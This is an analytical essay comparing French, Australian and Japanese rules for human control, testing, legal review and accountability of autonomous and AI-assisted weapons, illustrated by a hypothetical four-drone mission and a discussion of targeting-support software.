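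Pelliard asks for at least two of three ways of controlling an autonomous weapon, which are setting the limits of its mission, having justified trust that it will respect them, and being able to veto its action. He considers the veto the best guarantee, but it needs a link good enough to show what the machine is doing and what is around it, and he accepts that the link may fail under water or under jamming. Control then depends entirely on the mission limits and justified trust. This is a reasonable minimum for a torpedo in open sea, but it is weaker on land, where the surroundings can change within minutes and where Le Gleut and colleagues report almost complete jamming of radio and satellite navigation along parts of the Ukrainian front.

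### Four drones and a 25-square-kilometre box

A hypothetical case illustrates the scope of the guidelines. A French battalion has to cross a bridge at 06:30. Intelligence places two enemy rocket launchers of the same model in a 5-by-5-kilometre area to the east. The commander checks that the roads there are closed and sends four armed drones, each with one warhead. The framework allows them to attack that model of launcher, inside that area, between 06:00 and 06:30. One constraint is that a drone must not attack if it detects any other vehicle within 200 metres of the launcher.

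Each drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 500 metres wide. In half an hour it flies 50 kilometres, enough to cover the whole 25-square-kilometre area once if we ignore turns and overlaps. Four drones together see each place about every seven and a half minutes. A car at 40 kilometres an hour can cross the area in that time.

**At 06:10 the link fails.** G17 requires some means of keeping control but leaves the choice open. The drones could destroy themselves, fly home or carry on. If they carry on, the commander cannot use the power to cancel under G5 for the next twenty minutes. The joint doctrine centre's rule of keeping to the last framework favours carrying on, while paragraph 133 lists self-destruction first. An appendix includes the weapon's behaviour after a loss of communication among the questions for its legal review, so reviewers must consider it well before the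 mission, but the opinion does not say what that behaviour should be. It would help if G6 required a framework to specify it.

Jamming may also block satellite navigation. Suppose each drone then estimates its position from speed and heading, with an error of 2 per cent of the distance flown. By 06:30 it could be about 670 metres from its estimated position, and it might attack a launcher outside the permitted area while its software records the attack as inside. The guidelines do not mention this problem, but engineers could program the software to shrink the permitted area as the uncertainty grows.

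At 06:15, a dozen cars from a nearby village drive into the area. If the link still worked, command could cancel the attack under G5, and humanitarian law would oblige it to do so if the attack had become unlawful. With the link down, only the 200-metre constraint protects the cars, and it exists because this commander wrote it. G6 requires command to set constraints but does not specify which, so the duty to consider civilians comes from humanitarian law. The constraint is also imperfect. A car 400 metres from a launcher when a drone begins a twenty-second attack run will be about 180 metres away at impact, so the drone must keep checking until the end and be able to turn away. Another of the appendix's questions for the reviewers is what the weapon must do when it is uncertain about collateral damage.

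At 06:18, one drone detects a third launcher, 800 metres beyond the eastern edge of the area and apparently ready to fire. The opinion is clearest on this case. Under G6, the drone must not be able to leave the area by itself to follow the launcher. Under G7, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly validate a new framework. It can do neither while the link is down, so the drone has to leave the launcher alone, even if the launcher then fires on the bridge. If the drone had instead found an enemy command vehicle inside the area, attacking it would have meant changing the mission's targets, which only people may do under G5. If the manufacturer had never tested the software on command vehicles, an officer's approval would probably not be enough either, because attacking one would change the field of employment.

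At 06:28, a drone with a failing battery hands the task of tracking a launcher to another drone 4 kilometres away. G8 permits this within the framework. The second drone needs two minutes and 24 seconds to arrive, so it would strike 24 seconds after the time limit. The guidelines do not specify whether the limit applies to the start of an attack or to the impact. A careful commander would specify the impact, because by then the battalion will be moving and the assessment from before 06:00 will be out of date.

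### What counts as a target

The commander in the example assessed a situation with two launchers but sent four drones with permission to attack any launcher of that model. If four launchers are there, the drones may destroy all four. Whether the opinion allows this depends on what G5 and G6 mean by "target".

In French, both guidelines use the word *objectif*, which can mean an aim or a thing to attack. The French text uses it in both senses elsewhere. The Phalanx gun neutralises *objectifs* (targets), while soldiers supervise *objectifs de haut niveau* (high-level goals). If the word in G5 means the aim of the mission, here the protection of the bridge, the drones can move from one launcher to another without changing anything reserved for command. If it means an individual vehicle, every such move requires an officer. If it means a class of vehicle, the drones can switch launchers but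 may not attack a command car.

The class reading fits the rest of the opinion best. Command may assign identification and classification to the machine, which would have little point if a person always had to indicate the individual vehicle first. Le Gleut and colleagues read the opinion similarly. In their account, the human defines the mission's *objectifs*, the rules of engagement, the limits of space and time and the conditions for action, then supervises, and need not take part in each decision to engage. But they also say the human can interrupt the weapon, which the 2021 text does not guarantee for every system. The opinion's appendix leaves the matter to reviewers, with a question about how targets "will be designated". The committee does not ask for a limit on the number of attacks, though one would have tied the drones more closely to what the commander had assessed.

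### Opening fire and supervising goals

The definition of a partially autonomous weapon lists engagement among the functions that command can assign. Yet in paragraph 122 the committee finds it "fair to wonder" whether targeting and opening fire are special functions, and whether command may assign them at all. The two passages are compatible if the definition describes what such a weapon can be and paragraph 122 is about whether France should want a particular one. The French wording supports this reading, because it puts the question in the first person: can *I* accept assigning this function to the machine, and in the name of what?

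The committee wants a risk analysis that considers ethical principles and does not exclude any technology in advance to answer this question. It does not say who makes the final judgement or what result would oblige France to refuse a weapon. A staff that had already decided to buy the weapon could carry out the analysis, record the concerns and proceed. A fixed rule, such as one that no weapon may open fire on people without human approval, would be harder to evade. But it would also prevent the use of some weapons in cases where they might be defensible, such as guarding a ship against a crewed boat that attacks at high speed. The committee evidently preferred flexibility, so readers cannot tell from its text which weapons France will reject.

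Paragraph 132 is similarly loose. It describes human control as supervising high-level goals, not directly monitoring the weapon's combat actions. The joint doctrine centre's definitions, in the same document, count target designation and weapon engagement among "high level tasks" and call the mission a "very high-level" task. A reader who takes "high-level" in the centre's sense would expect the supervisor to watch each designation and each shot. But the contrast with combat actions suggests that the supervisor mainly follows the progress of the mission. For the four drones, that might mean a screen showing two launchers destroyed and two drones still searching, but not what they are about to hit.

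To keep this control from becoming empty, the committee requires that soldiers have enough information to follow the mission, predict what the machine will do next and take over when necessary. In paragraph 101 it adds that people must not serve as a last resort for any situation the automation cannot handle. It is concerned, among other things, about the tendency to trust a machine blindly. These demands are sound, but they are hard to meet when soldiers supervise only the goals. Someone who has followed only the mission's progress for fifteen minutes, and then sees a warning about civilian cars, must first find out where each drone is and what it is attacking. If the attack run lasts twenty seconds, they may take over too late.

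### Who answers for the result

Under Principle P2, human responsibility for the design, deployment and use of decision-making autonomy in lethal weapons is inviolable, whether or not anyone calls the weapon autonomous. In the French text, which is firmer, the principle is *indérogeable*, open to no exception, and human responsibility must be engaged in all circumstances. The committee reasons that a weapon is a thing and so cannot bear responsibility, and that its autonomy does not excuse the people who authorised its use. Pelliard likewise writes that every military leader knows that delegating a task does not remove responsibility for it.

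P2 thus rules out the defence that the machine did it, but does not establish which person is responsible. In paragraphs 89 to 92 of the opinion, the committee explains why that can be difficult, using the case of an automatic weapon that destroys a non-hostile aircraft. It asks whether responsibility lies with the operational chain, from the decision-maker to the soldier who used the system. Investigators would also have to find out who chose to use the weapon in that environment, whether those people knew an error was possible, whether the deployment followed doctrine, and whether the designers had documented the risks. The answers may point to different people, each of whom may have acted reasonably on what the others had told them.

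The committee's main response, G11, calls for a formal chain of responsibility covering definition, design, development, qualification and use. People map out beforehand who is responsible for what, without trying to predict what a court would decide after an incident. The map starts with the procurement body, the armed forces and industry, and continues through doctrine to the operation order.

Without such a map, the people responsible for a mistake by the drones could each blame another. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian crane lorry in 200 for a launcher, and the drones kill a driver as a result. If forty such lorries pass under the drones' sensors in the half hour, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. A commander who knew the error rate and expected that much traffic took a serious risk with civilian lives. If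 the testers knew the rate but left it out of the manual, the fault lies with them or with whoever approved the manual. If nobody tested the software on crane lorries, investigators can ask who wrote the test plan.

The map needs evidence as well as names. Under G18, qualification should make it possible to investigate an incident, but none of the guidelines expressly requires the weapon to record what it detected and why it fired. In a 2026 proposal for a European resolution, the Assemblée nationale lists the traceability of decisions among the matters that autonomy directly affects. A record matters a great deal for the drones, because one-way weapons destroy their memory on impact and these had no link to transmit it first.

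Criminal law covers less than P2 seems to imply. The committee's appendix reprints the relevant provisions of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under the statute, war crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake about the facts can rule out both. Commanders are also liable for crimes committed by forces under their control if they failed to prevent them. This rule fits drones poorly, because a machine does not itself commit a crime for its commander to prevent.

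The French penal code goes further and punishes some negligence. But people who contributed to a harm only indirectly are liable for negligence only if they breached a duty of care laid down by law in a manifestly deliberate way, or if their misconduct exposed others to a particularly serious risk they must have known about. Programmers and procurement officials will usually count as indirect contributors, and a commander whose drone chose its own target might claim to be one too. Under the code, a company can be criminally liable, but the state cannot.

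A fatal mistake can still happen when everyone has done their job. Suppose the testers recorded a one in 200 risk of a mistake, the commander read it and had the roads closed, but a single lorry got through and the weapon hit it, killing the driver. No one is guilty, and it would be wrong to invent a culprit, since French law holds people criminally liable only for their own conduct. Artillery also kills people by accident without anyone being at fault, but an officer can normally explain why they chose the target. The committee warns that the correlations in machine-learning software mostly have no meaning for a human, so there may be no explanation to give the driver's family. Under the opinion, military leaders are still accountable for the use of force, under the authority of the president and the government. They are accountable for choosing to use such weapons at all, and that accountability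 is more political than legal.

Because the link was lost, the soldier supervising the drones after 06:10 could not have stopped them, and it would be unfair to hold that soldier responsible for not doing so. Responsibility falls instead on whoever decided that the drones should keep attacking without contact. That may have been an engineer who set a default years earlier, a doctrine writer, or the commander who accepted the default that morning. G11 covers design and use, but its map will help with this accident only if it identifies the person responsible for that decision.

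## Rules for research, design, training and doctrine in France, Australia and Japan

Much of what a commander can control in battle depends on choices that other people made years earlier. Officers wrote the requirement, engineers built and tested the software, lawyers reviewed it and instructors trained the crew. France, Australia and Japan have all published rules or advice for these earlier stages. The three countries differ in who checks the work and in whether failing a check stops the project.

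### Research on weapons France will not use

The French Defense Ethics Committee rejects fully autonomous weapons in principle P3, but in P4 it supports continued French research on military AI and weapon automation. Without this research, the committee argues, France would fall behind in science and technology and be unable to counter enemies who develop fully autonomous weapons. It thinks a hostile state or terrorist group will probably use such weapons against French troops or civilians one day. In guideline G3, it therefore calls for research that would let French forces neutralise enemy weapons, whether fully or partially autonomous, without using fully autonomous ones themselves.

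A state can consistently study a weapon it has renounced, just as states that have given up chemical weapons still test gas masks. But testing a defence against a weapon that rewrites its own rules of engagement requires something that behaves like that weapon. A simulation or an unarmed drone raises little difficulty, whereas an armed prototype would come very close to the manufacture that P3 rules out. The committee wants a strict ethical framework and compliance checks to prevent a gradual shift towards weapons that escape human control, but it does not say where permitted research ends. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) describes the French ministry as opposed even to research on fully autonomous lethal weapons, a stricter position than the committee's advice.

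Under G2, France should also keep track of foreign definitions, government positions and new technologies, and compare them with its own view. One reason is interoperability. In a joint operation, an ally may bring a weapon that France would classify differently, and French officers should know this before they plan attacks with it.

### Five benefits and five guarantees

The committee groups the military benefits of partially autonomous weapons under five headings. Performance mainly means reacting to very fast or numerous threats, such as missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound or a swarm of small armed drones. Pertinence means coping with a flood of sensor data and getting through strong defences. Precision covers more accurate strikes and better estimates of collateral damage. Protection means keeping soldiers away from roadside bombs and chemical contamination, and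 permanence means that a machine can stay in an area longer than a crew could. The case for precision is the weakest, because the committee writes only that automation "could" improve it, by taking in more parameters and removing fatigue and stress, and offers no test results.

Of the five guarantees, command means keeping the chain of responsibility intact, and risk control means analysing risks, validating the system and learning from its use. Compliance means legal checks throughout the weapon's life, and competence means training. Confidence depends on formal testing and approval (qualification) of critical functions, control over hardware and software, and clear responsibilities.

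In the opinion's summary, the committee weighs the benefits against the risks but treats the five guarantees as conditions. France should contemplate designing or using such a weapon only if it can provide all of them. On a strict reading, no gain in speed can make up for an untrained crew. Requiring every guarantee is safer than striking a single overall balance, because the same feature of a weapon often brings both a benefit and a risk. Speed helps against a missile but also pushes people out of the decision. Keeping soldiers out of danger saves their lives, but the committee warns that it may tempt political leaders to use these weapons where they are not fully justified. The committee sets no measure for any of the guarantees, so somebody has to decide how much training or testing is enough.

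### Design and testing in France

G16 requires the analysis of a weapon's risks, functions and values to start when the armed forces first write down what they need, and to cover devices and software that they buy off the shelf. Under G12, the risk analysis must be based on French constitutional principles and military ethics. Starting early matters because the people writing a requirement may settle an ethical question before anyone has discussed it. For example, if the army asks for an armed drone that finds self-propelled howitzers and "completes its mission" under jamming, a contractor who meets that requirement will deliver a drone that nobody can stop once the link fails.

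In an appendix to the opinion, the committee lists questions that would expose the problem, for use in both acquisition and legal review. They include up to what point command should be able to cancel the system's action, when soldier and machine must exchange information, and how much mental effort the system will require of its operators. Others concern database updates, learning during missions, and what the system does when a sensor fails. But the committee marks no answer as unacceptable. A project team could reply that command can cancel the attack only before launch, and the appendix would not require the team to change the design.

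For testing, the committee recommends considering a function's impact and its level of supervision together, with extensive qualification for AI functions that have a strong potential impact and little supervision. As a rough example, the army might accept at most one wrong attack for every thousand harmless vehicles that the drone examines. If the software fires by itself, testers who want 95 per cent confidence need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, because software that erred once in a thousand times would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If an operator checks every proposed attack and catches nine out of ten wrong ones, the software may err once in a hundred times, and about 300 error-free trials are enough. The operator's catch rate also needs testing, because the lower number depends on it. Both numbers assume independent trials, and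 trials on one training ground in one week are hardly independent.

Under G13, France should validate both technical performance and the way troops use the weapon, before the weapon enters service and throughout its life. Under G14, reports from operations go to technical and legal authorities as well as to the forces. If the howitzer drone attacked a tractor, for example, the people who approved the drone would learn of the attack.

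In G19, the committee asks for particular attention to national control over the technology in critical functions, including its design, production and maintenance. The committee wants to preserve France's strategic autonomy, and it fears that project managers and operators will lose their grasp of very complex systems. Security is another reason, because attackers can poison training data or install a backdoor in the software, and the committee warns that a weapon is easier to divert when no person makes the final decision to open fire. National control gives French engineers a better chance of inspecting the code, though it doesn't remove these dangers. G19 does not prohibit foreign components. Under G20, specifications should reflect the state of the art, including partners' work when weapons are developed jointly.

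### Legal review in France

France has made the legal review of new weapons part of its procurement process. According to the committee, reviewers examine a weapon as required during preparation, production and operational use. During use, which is often the longest phase, France must repeat the review if obsolescence or new technology changes the weapon's functions in a way that could call the earlier legal opinion into question. A change of doctrine can also require a new review, even if the hardware is unchanged. The committee wants a complete review whenever developers give a lethal weapon decision-making autonomy, especially for identification, classification and opening fire. It adds that French law can be more restrictive than international humanitarian law.

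The procedure's weak point is deciding when a review must be repeated. If a contractor retrains the drone's recognition software every month, somebody has to judge each time whether the change is big enough to require another legal review. An engineer may see only a small gain in accuracy where a lawyer would see a new kind of target. In G15 the committee asks for methods suited to this problem but does not supply them. It describes how the procedure should work but gives no example of a completed review, so its account does not show how strictly France applies the procedure.

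### Doctrine, training and the ministry's response

Each service's chief of staff decides when to bring a weapon into service, after consulting the chief of the defence staff. Doctrine has to exist before that. Under G10, doctrine should explain the functions that involve automated decisions and set conditions and limits of use, based on performance and ethics. For example, if tests showed that the drone confused howitzers with snow-covered tractors, doctrine could forbid its use over farmland in winter. The committee expects such limits to change as the weapon does, so it wants them revised regularly.

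The training guidelines cover far more people than the crew. G21 applies to strategic leaders, theatre commanders, tactical leaders and operators, and G24 includes the subject in initial military training. Under G22, the armed forces should adapt their training as the weapons become more complex. Under G23, the engineers, researchers and diplomats who work on autonomy should understand its risks, and G25 extends this to public authorities. Training should also warn soldiers against blindly trusting the machine, though a warning may not be enough if the machine has been right for months.

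Little is public about how much of the committee's advice the ministry has adopted. The ministry promised a response in 2021, but the 25 guidelines are hard to trace in published doctrine, procurement rules or budget law. Neither the legal review nor continued spending on military AI is evidence of the committee's influence. France had set the review's conditions before the committee's opinion appeared, and Parly had announced the spending two years earlier.

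### Australia's system of control

At the Geneva talks in 2019, Australia presented its approach in *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which appears in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. The paper's central idea is that human control builds up over the whole life of a weapon. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, explains this with a rifle. Before a soldier fires it, the government has directed the army to acquire it, others have checked that it performs as expected and meets legal standards, the soldier has learned to use it, and commanders have limited when and how to shoot.

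The paper divides this control into nine stages, which the Australian defence department's research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), lists by title. For the howitzer drone they might work like this:

1. **Legal and policy framework:** the government decides what kinds of weapon it wants and under which rules.
2. **Design and development:** engineers build in limits, such as a block on attacks outside a set area.
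3. **Testing, evaluation and review:** testers measure how often the drone mistakes other vehicles for howitzers, and lawyers review the results.
4. **Acceptance, training and certification:** the army takes the drone into service and qualifies its crews.
5. **Pre-deployment selection:** planners decide whether the drone suits a particular operation.
6. **Weapon use parameters:** they fix the permitted targets, area and hours.
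7. **Pre-deployment certification and training:** the crew practises for the terrain and the enemy it will meet.
8. **Strategic and military controls for the use of force:** commanders apply rules of engagement and targeting directives.
9. **After-action evaluation:** investigators pass what they learn back to everyone involved in the earlier stages.

Sanders, who served as a legal officer in the Australian Army, concludes from this that, with suitable design and deployment controls, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Sanders uses "fully autonomous" more broadly than the French committee, and the howitzer drone would qualify. If the drone could not assess proportionality in a setting such as a village, a control at the programming or deployment stage could prevent strikes there.

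Sanders supports the approach but identifies ways it could fail. The nine stages largely describe what a modern military already does, so a ministry could adopt them without doing anything new about autonomy. With so many people involved, each may also assume that legal compliance is someone else's responsibility. The most serious gap is that Australia had not specified which legal judgements a person must make in real time, or what standard the machine must meet at each stage. Without those standards, a bad weapon could pass all nine stages.

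### The Australian Method and the 2026 policy

DSTG's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Australian Department of Defence, 2021) provides tools for people who run AI projects. The department released it in February 2021, about a year and a half after the workshop that produced it. Of the 104 people who attended, 56 used an online platform to propose 84 hypotheses, add evidence for or against them, and vote. The organisers kept the hypotheses that had strong support and enough evidence and contributors. After further consultation, they arranged the topics under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. DSTG acknowledges that the procedure captures what persuaded the people at one workshop, and says that the report does not represent the government's views.

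DSTG wants a separate estimate of whether an object belongs to any class in the model, because the usual confidence score cannot provide one. For example, if a drone's software was trained only on howitzers, tanks and lorries, it has to classify a combine harvester as one of the three, and it may report "howitzer" with 95 per cent confidence. DSTG also warns of "moral crumple zones", where an operator takes the blame for faults that arose elsewhere in the system.

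DSTG's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* contains three tools. Project managers and their teams can use the first two, an ethics checklist and a risk matrix, to manage ethical risks. In the third, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, the contractor sets out how its software will meet the government's legal and ethical requirements. Officials can then follow progress and use the plan to prepare the Article 36 review. This is useful because lawyers often depend on information that only the manufacturer has. DSTG's *Case Study* applied the Method to an imaginary tactical command system, so it could not show how contractors fill in such a plan under a real deadline.

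Australia's newest text, the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), published in March, is official policy. It lists neither the 2019 paper nor the Method among its related documents, so it does not formally revise them. It keeps the idea of controls at every stage of a technology's life. At each stage, an identifiable Accountable Officer answers for the AI system. Before handing over to the next officer, they must document, accept and communicate the system's risks, limitations and controls. They remain accountable for tasks they delegate. Staff who work on AI in a weapon must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary.

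This partly addresses Sanders's worry that everyone will leave legal compliance to someone else. The policy sets looser requirements for human control itself. The Accountable Officer must ensure that an "appropriate" control model applies, and the examples range from direct human oversight to machines teamed with other machines. The department sets no minimum level of control for lethal weapons. It gives capability managers and capability sponsors as examples of Accountable Officers, so the person who accepts the risks may also be the one who wants the weapon delivered.

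The policy also leaves open whether Australia would rule out any class of weapon. At a press conference in August 2026, a journalist asked the chief of the defence force, Admiral Mark Hammond, about an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. Hammond called it "a decision for government" (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

### Japan's three steps

Japan's guideline lets reviewers end a project. Defence minister Nakatani announced it on 6 June 2025 and linked military AI to new ways of fighting and a rapidly declining population (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). The guideline applies from the first concept to the end of research and development, and mainly to prototypes. The ministry's projects include an uncrewed combat-support vessel, a system of ground robots and AI for drones (Japan's Ministry of Defense,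 *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application*, 2025).

Officials first classify the system by risk. If the AI's output does not affect any function with destructive capability, the risk is low and the project office does its own assessment. Anything else goes to a legal and policy review before the project starts. Legal experts and the responsible offices check whether the concept allows for distinction, proportionality and precaution and complies with other international and domestic law. They also apply a policy test, requirement A-2, which excludes lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". The ministry cancels the project if the concept fails. Otherwise, the system counts as high-risk and goes to technical review.

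The technical reviewers are staff of Japan's Ministry of Defense with AI expertise, who consult outsiders when necessary. They examine the project before it starts, before design approval, before testing and before operation. They check it against seven requirements, on human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, verifiability, reliability, safety and legal compliance. An appendix suggests ways of checking some of these, taken from an American toolkit. They include a nine-question test of how far people trust a system and software that detects when incoming data no longer resemble the training data.

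Requirement A-2 is firmer than anything in the Australian policy, but its scope depends heavily on the word "completely". Reviewers must look for an "appropriate level of human judgment" and a responsible chain of command, but they are not told when the judgement has to take place. Ministry officials screen the projects themselves, which is why The Japan Times regards objectivity as a key challenge. It also points out that much depends on companies' willingness to disclose AI data. Reviewers can hardly check training data for bias if they cannot see it.

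The ministry calls the guideline a living document, but Version 1 still appears to be current in late 2026. Japan's AI safety institute lists it among Japanese AI texts with no sign of a revision (Japan AISI, 2025). Pressure to use more AI is growing. Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) quotes a ministry analysis that favours maximum use with continued human involvement, and an official who warns that Japan must keep pace with the American military to work with it.

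A-2 may be hard to apply to the drones that will accompany Japan's next fighter aircraft. In a research call from August 2026, *ＡＩ技術の適用方法の具体化に関する研究に係る説明書* (2026), Japan's Ministry of Defense seeks AI for these drones. They must perceive their surroundings, judge and act appropriately even when instructions stop arriving, and be able to explain the basis of their judgement to the pilot. An explanation given after an attack would help investigators but would give the pilot no control over the attack.

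### One targeting function in three procedures

Suppose each of the three ministries considers the same version of the howitzer drone. A commander sets an area and a time limit, and the drone's machine-learning software then finds and attacks self-propelled howitzers without further approval, even when the enemy jams the link.

In Japan, the project goes to legal and policy review before it can start, because the AI's output controls a warhead. It would probably pass A-2, because a person chooses the type of target, the area and the time. But a strict reviewer could find that appropriate judgement requires a person at the moment of attack, and the ministry would then have to cancel the project. In Australia, the Accountable Officer would take legal advice and could decide that limits set before launch are an appropriate form of control. French officials following the opinion would treat the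 drone as partially autonomous, provided it had the necessary safeguards and could not change its own rules. They would also have to justify letting it open fire. The drone could therefore go ahead in all three countries, but an early refusal is most likely in Japan.

The French approach is the most specific about where to concentrate testing, since this function combines high impact with almost no supervision. Japan specifies when reviewers must examine the project, and Australia requires controls in proportion to the consequences. None of the three sets a maximum error rate, so a team in any of these countries could run 300 trials instead of the 3,000 from the earlier calculation, and would have to justify the smaller number only to its own reviewers.

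The results diverge more if the software only proposes targets and a person fires. The French committee leaves such decision-support systems out of its opinion. The Australian policy covers them because it applies to all military AI in the department and the forces. In Japan, their classification depends on whether a proposal "affects" a destructive function. A proposal shown on the screen of the drone's operator seems to. But if the software runs at a headquarters that passes target lists to other units, the project office might classify it as low-risk and do the assessment itself. That would be a mistake, because the same people die whether an operator accepts a wrong proposal or a drone acts on it alone.

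If engineers write the recognition rules by hand instead of using machine learning, the Japanese guideline no longer applies, because the ministry defines AI as machine learning. Japan's ordinary rules for weapons still apply. The French opinion also still applies, because its definition depends on which functions command assigns to the machine.

After the drone has been in service for a year, the army wants it to attack a newer howitzer as well, and a contractor retrains the software. French reviewers should examine the drone again if the change could alter their earlier opinion, and the committee's rules on the field of employment would probably also require it to be requalified. In Australia, the officer accountable at that point would have to document the new risks and seek legal advice if the change called for another review. The Japanese guideline covers the drone only through research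 and development, after which the units that use it manage its risks. The guideline would therefore not require the reviewers who approved the drone for the older howitzer to review it again, unless the ministry treated the retraining as a new project.

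## France after 2021: the 2025 opinion on military AI and the 2026 call for a treaty

### Software that only proposes targets

The French Defence Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion covers a drone that finds and attacks a howitzer by itself, but not headquarters software that finds the same howitzer and sends its position to a gun crew. One reason for leaving out such decision-support systems is that the minister had asked about autonomous lethal weapons, and this software has no warhead. Another is that an officer reads its proposal and decides, a crew fires on that officer's order, and the law of armed conflict applies to both.

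These reasons hold only if the officer really decides. An officer who approves nearly everything on the screen has left the choice of targets to the software. Yet the 2021 conditions still do not apply, so command need not set a framework for the software's use and engineers need not build safeguards into it. In *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des affaires européennes*, the Socialist deputy Pribetich (2026) warns that human intervention may gradually be reduced to formally validating decisions that automated systems have largely prepared.

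The hardest example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for officers to approve as targets. According to a 2026 amendment in the Assemblée nationale, operators took 20 seconds on average to decide on a strike. In a committee debate that July, recorded in *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), the deputy Aurélien Saintoul cited an article by the Israeli researcher Ori Schwarz and said, more cautiously, that approval sometimes took only 20 seconds. Saintoul's claim leaves open the possibility that most checks were long, which a 20-second average would rule out.

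The figure comes from interviews with anonymous intelligence officers that Israeli journalists published in April 2024. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts must examine each target independently. That reply describes what the rules require but leaves open how long officers actually spent on each name.

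At the reported 20 seconds per name, one officer can check 180 names an hour. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the software is wrong about one name in twenty and such a quick check catches a third of the mistakes. The officer would catch three of the nine mistakes and approve attacks on six people who should not be on the list. A drone with one warhead can make only one such mistake. The 2021 opinion sets detailed conditions for the drone and none for the software, although the software could do more harm.

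### The opinion of January 2025

The committee addressed this kind of software in its *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, delivered on 14 January 2025. The opinion contains nine principles and twelve guidelines and covers all military AI, which the committee describes as a much broader field than autonomous weapons and not to be confused with them. Its examples include an offline translator for soldiers' phones, an application that recognises spare parts from a photograph, and the DeMAIA system, which draws a red rectangle around people or equipment that it detects up to three kilometres from an armoured vehicle.

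The committee's list of uses includes "targeting support, or even targeting" and "combat decision support, or even combat decision-making". The examples under both headings are modest, such as better estimates of collateral damage, but the words "or even" cover software that does more than advise. Later in the opinion, the committee writes that an AI system exists to inform decisions and that people must evaluate the risks and decide whether to accept them. The two passages are consistent only if "decision-making" means minor choices within limits that an officer has already accepted.

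The list also includes "situational assessment" among the combat tasks that AI can contribute to or even perform. Under the 2021 opinion, assessing the situation and reporting are the only tasks that command may never hand over. The committee has thus kept the double meaning the phrase had in 2021.

The biggest change for decision-support systems concerns legal review. In 2021 the committee wanted a complete review whenever developers gave a lethal weapon decision-making autonomy. It now wants one whenever they develop an AI technology or integrate it into a system that the armed forces use, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire. Software that marks people as militants classifies them, so lawyers would have to review it even though it doesn't fire a weapon. The committee holds that AI is not itself a weapon and that no treaty could prohibit it as one, but it accepts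 that the law of armed conflict may already forbid some uses of it.

Principle 7 requires a clearly defined use case for each system, and the armed forces must test, verify and approve it for that use. They must repeat the checks as the system and its applications change, as often as the stakes warrant. If testers had approved a program for finding armoured vehicles in satellite images of open country, a military staff could not use it to pick out people in a city without new approval. The use case corresponds to the field of employment in the 2021 opinion, but the 2025 opinion has no equivalent of the employment framework for a single mission. A program with an approved use case could therefore propose targets day after day without anyone setting limits for a particular operation.

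Under Principle 8, the human decision must take account of the context, including whether the surroundings are hostile or permissive (meaning that forces meet little resistance). It must also remain subordinate to the situation assessment, for which command is responsible at the strategic, operational or tactical level. The rule on responsibility matches the 2021 opinion, but the emphasis on context is stronger. That emphasis can support opposite conclusions, because a hostile environment leaves less time to check a proposal but may also be a crowded city where a mistake would kill more people.

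Principle 9 keeps the French rule of subsidiarity and adds that officers must report their decisions to the level above. In a targeting program, this duty could expose a problem like the one reported about Lavender, because a general who receives a report of 180 approvals in an hour has reason to ask how anyone checked them. But the committee does not specify what a report must contain, and the general could not tell from a count of targets alone how long the approvals took.

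### Checking, doubting and answering for the result

Most of the 2025 guidelines are meant to keep operators capable of judgement. Guideline 5 calls for studies of how people use these systems in operational conditions, including when equipment has partly failed. The committee wants designers to consider fatigue, stress and skill when deciding how much human control is enough, but without restricting the system's capabilities, because the armed forces could then lose its benefits. If a study found that a proper check took ten minutes, a staff that valued the system for its speed would have to give up much of that speed or accept weaker control. The committee calls the question complex and leaves the choice open.

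Under guideline 7, soldiers should learn to understand the documents that explain how a system reaches its results, and to recognise when a function is degraded, compromised or insufficient. Guideline 8 requires them to keep practising the basics of their work so that they can fight without AI. An analyst who has never built a target file by hand will struggle to see what is missing from one a machine has assembled.

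The committee also says that operators and commanders must be able to reach a different decision from the system's result, drawing on their own experience, intuition or discussion with their staff, and that others must accept such doubts as legitimate. A commander who has doubts should check "whenever possible". This protects an officer who hesitates, which is valuable in a headquarters that rewards speed, but it does little about an officer who feels no doubt, and people have few occasions to doubt a machine that is usually right. The committee elsewhere asks for training against over-reliance, but it sets no minimum time for a check or minimum amount of evidence for an officer to look at.

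In paragraph 57, the committee wants the tool to be robust enough to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" when commanders must decide fast and have more information than they can absorb. Commanders are least able to catch an error at such moments. Protection then has to come from earlier testing, so the quality of the work under principle 7 matters more than the presence of a person.

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name and felt no doubt would probably comply with the letter of the 2025 guidelines if the system had passed its reviews and tests. The officer could still breach the duty of precaution in humanitarian law, which predates both opinions and remains the strongest limit on hurried approval.

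The committee repeats its 2021 position on responsibility in almost the same terms. In Guideline 9, it asks for clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever the system does. Guideline 10 lists people whose responsibilities must be defined, including manufacturers, programmers, users, supervisors and annotators, who label the data from which the software learns. Annotators are a useful addition since 2021, because if one labelled ambulances as military lorries, every later user could follow the rules and still attack an ambulance. But a longer list also gives each person more people to blame, unless the definitions specify who had the last chance to find the mistake.

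### A level of automation that command can change

Guideline 6 caused the most argument. It is based on the premise that circumstances dictate the criteria for accepting automation, and it recommends that AI should, where appropriate, allow command "and its delegates" to adjust the level of automation of certain functions. The reason, according to paragraph 58, is that forces must be able to automate certain tasks to keep up the speed and scale of operations in saturation attacks, against an enemy that uses automated systems, or more broadly in high-intensity combat.

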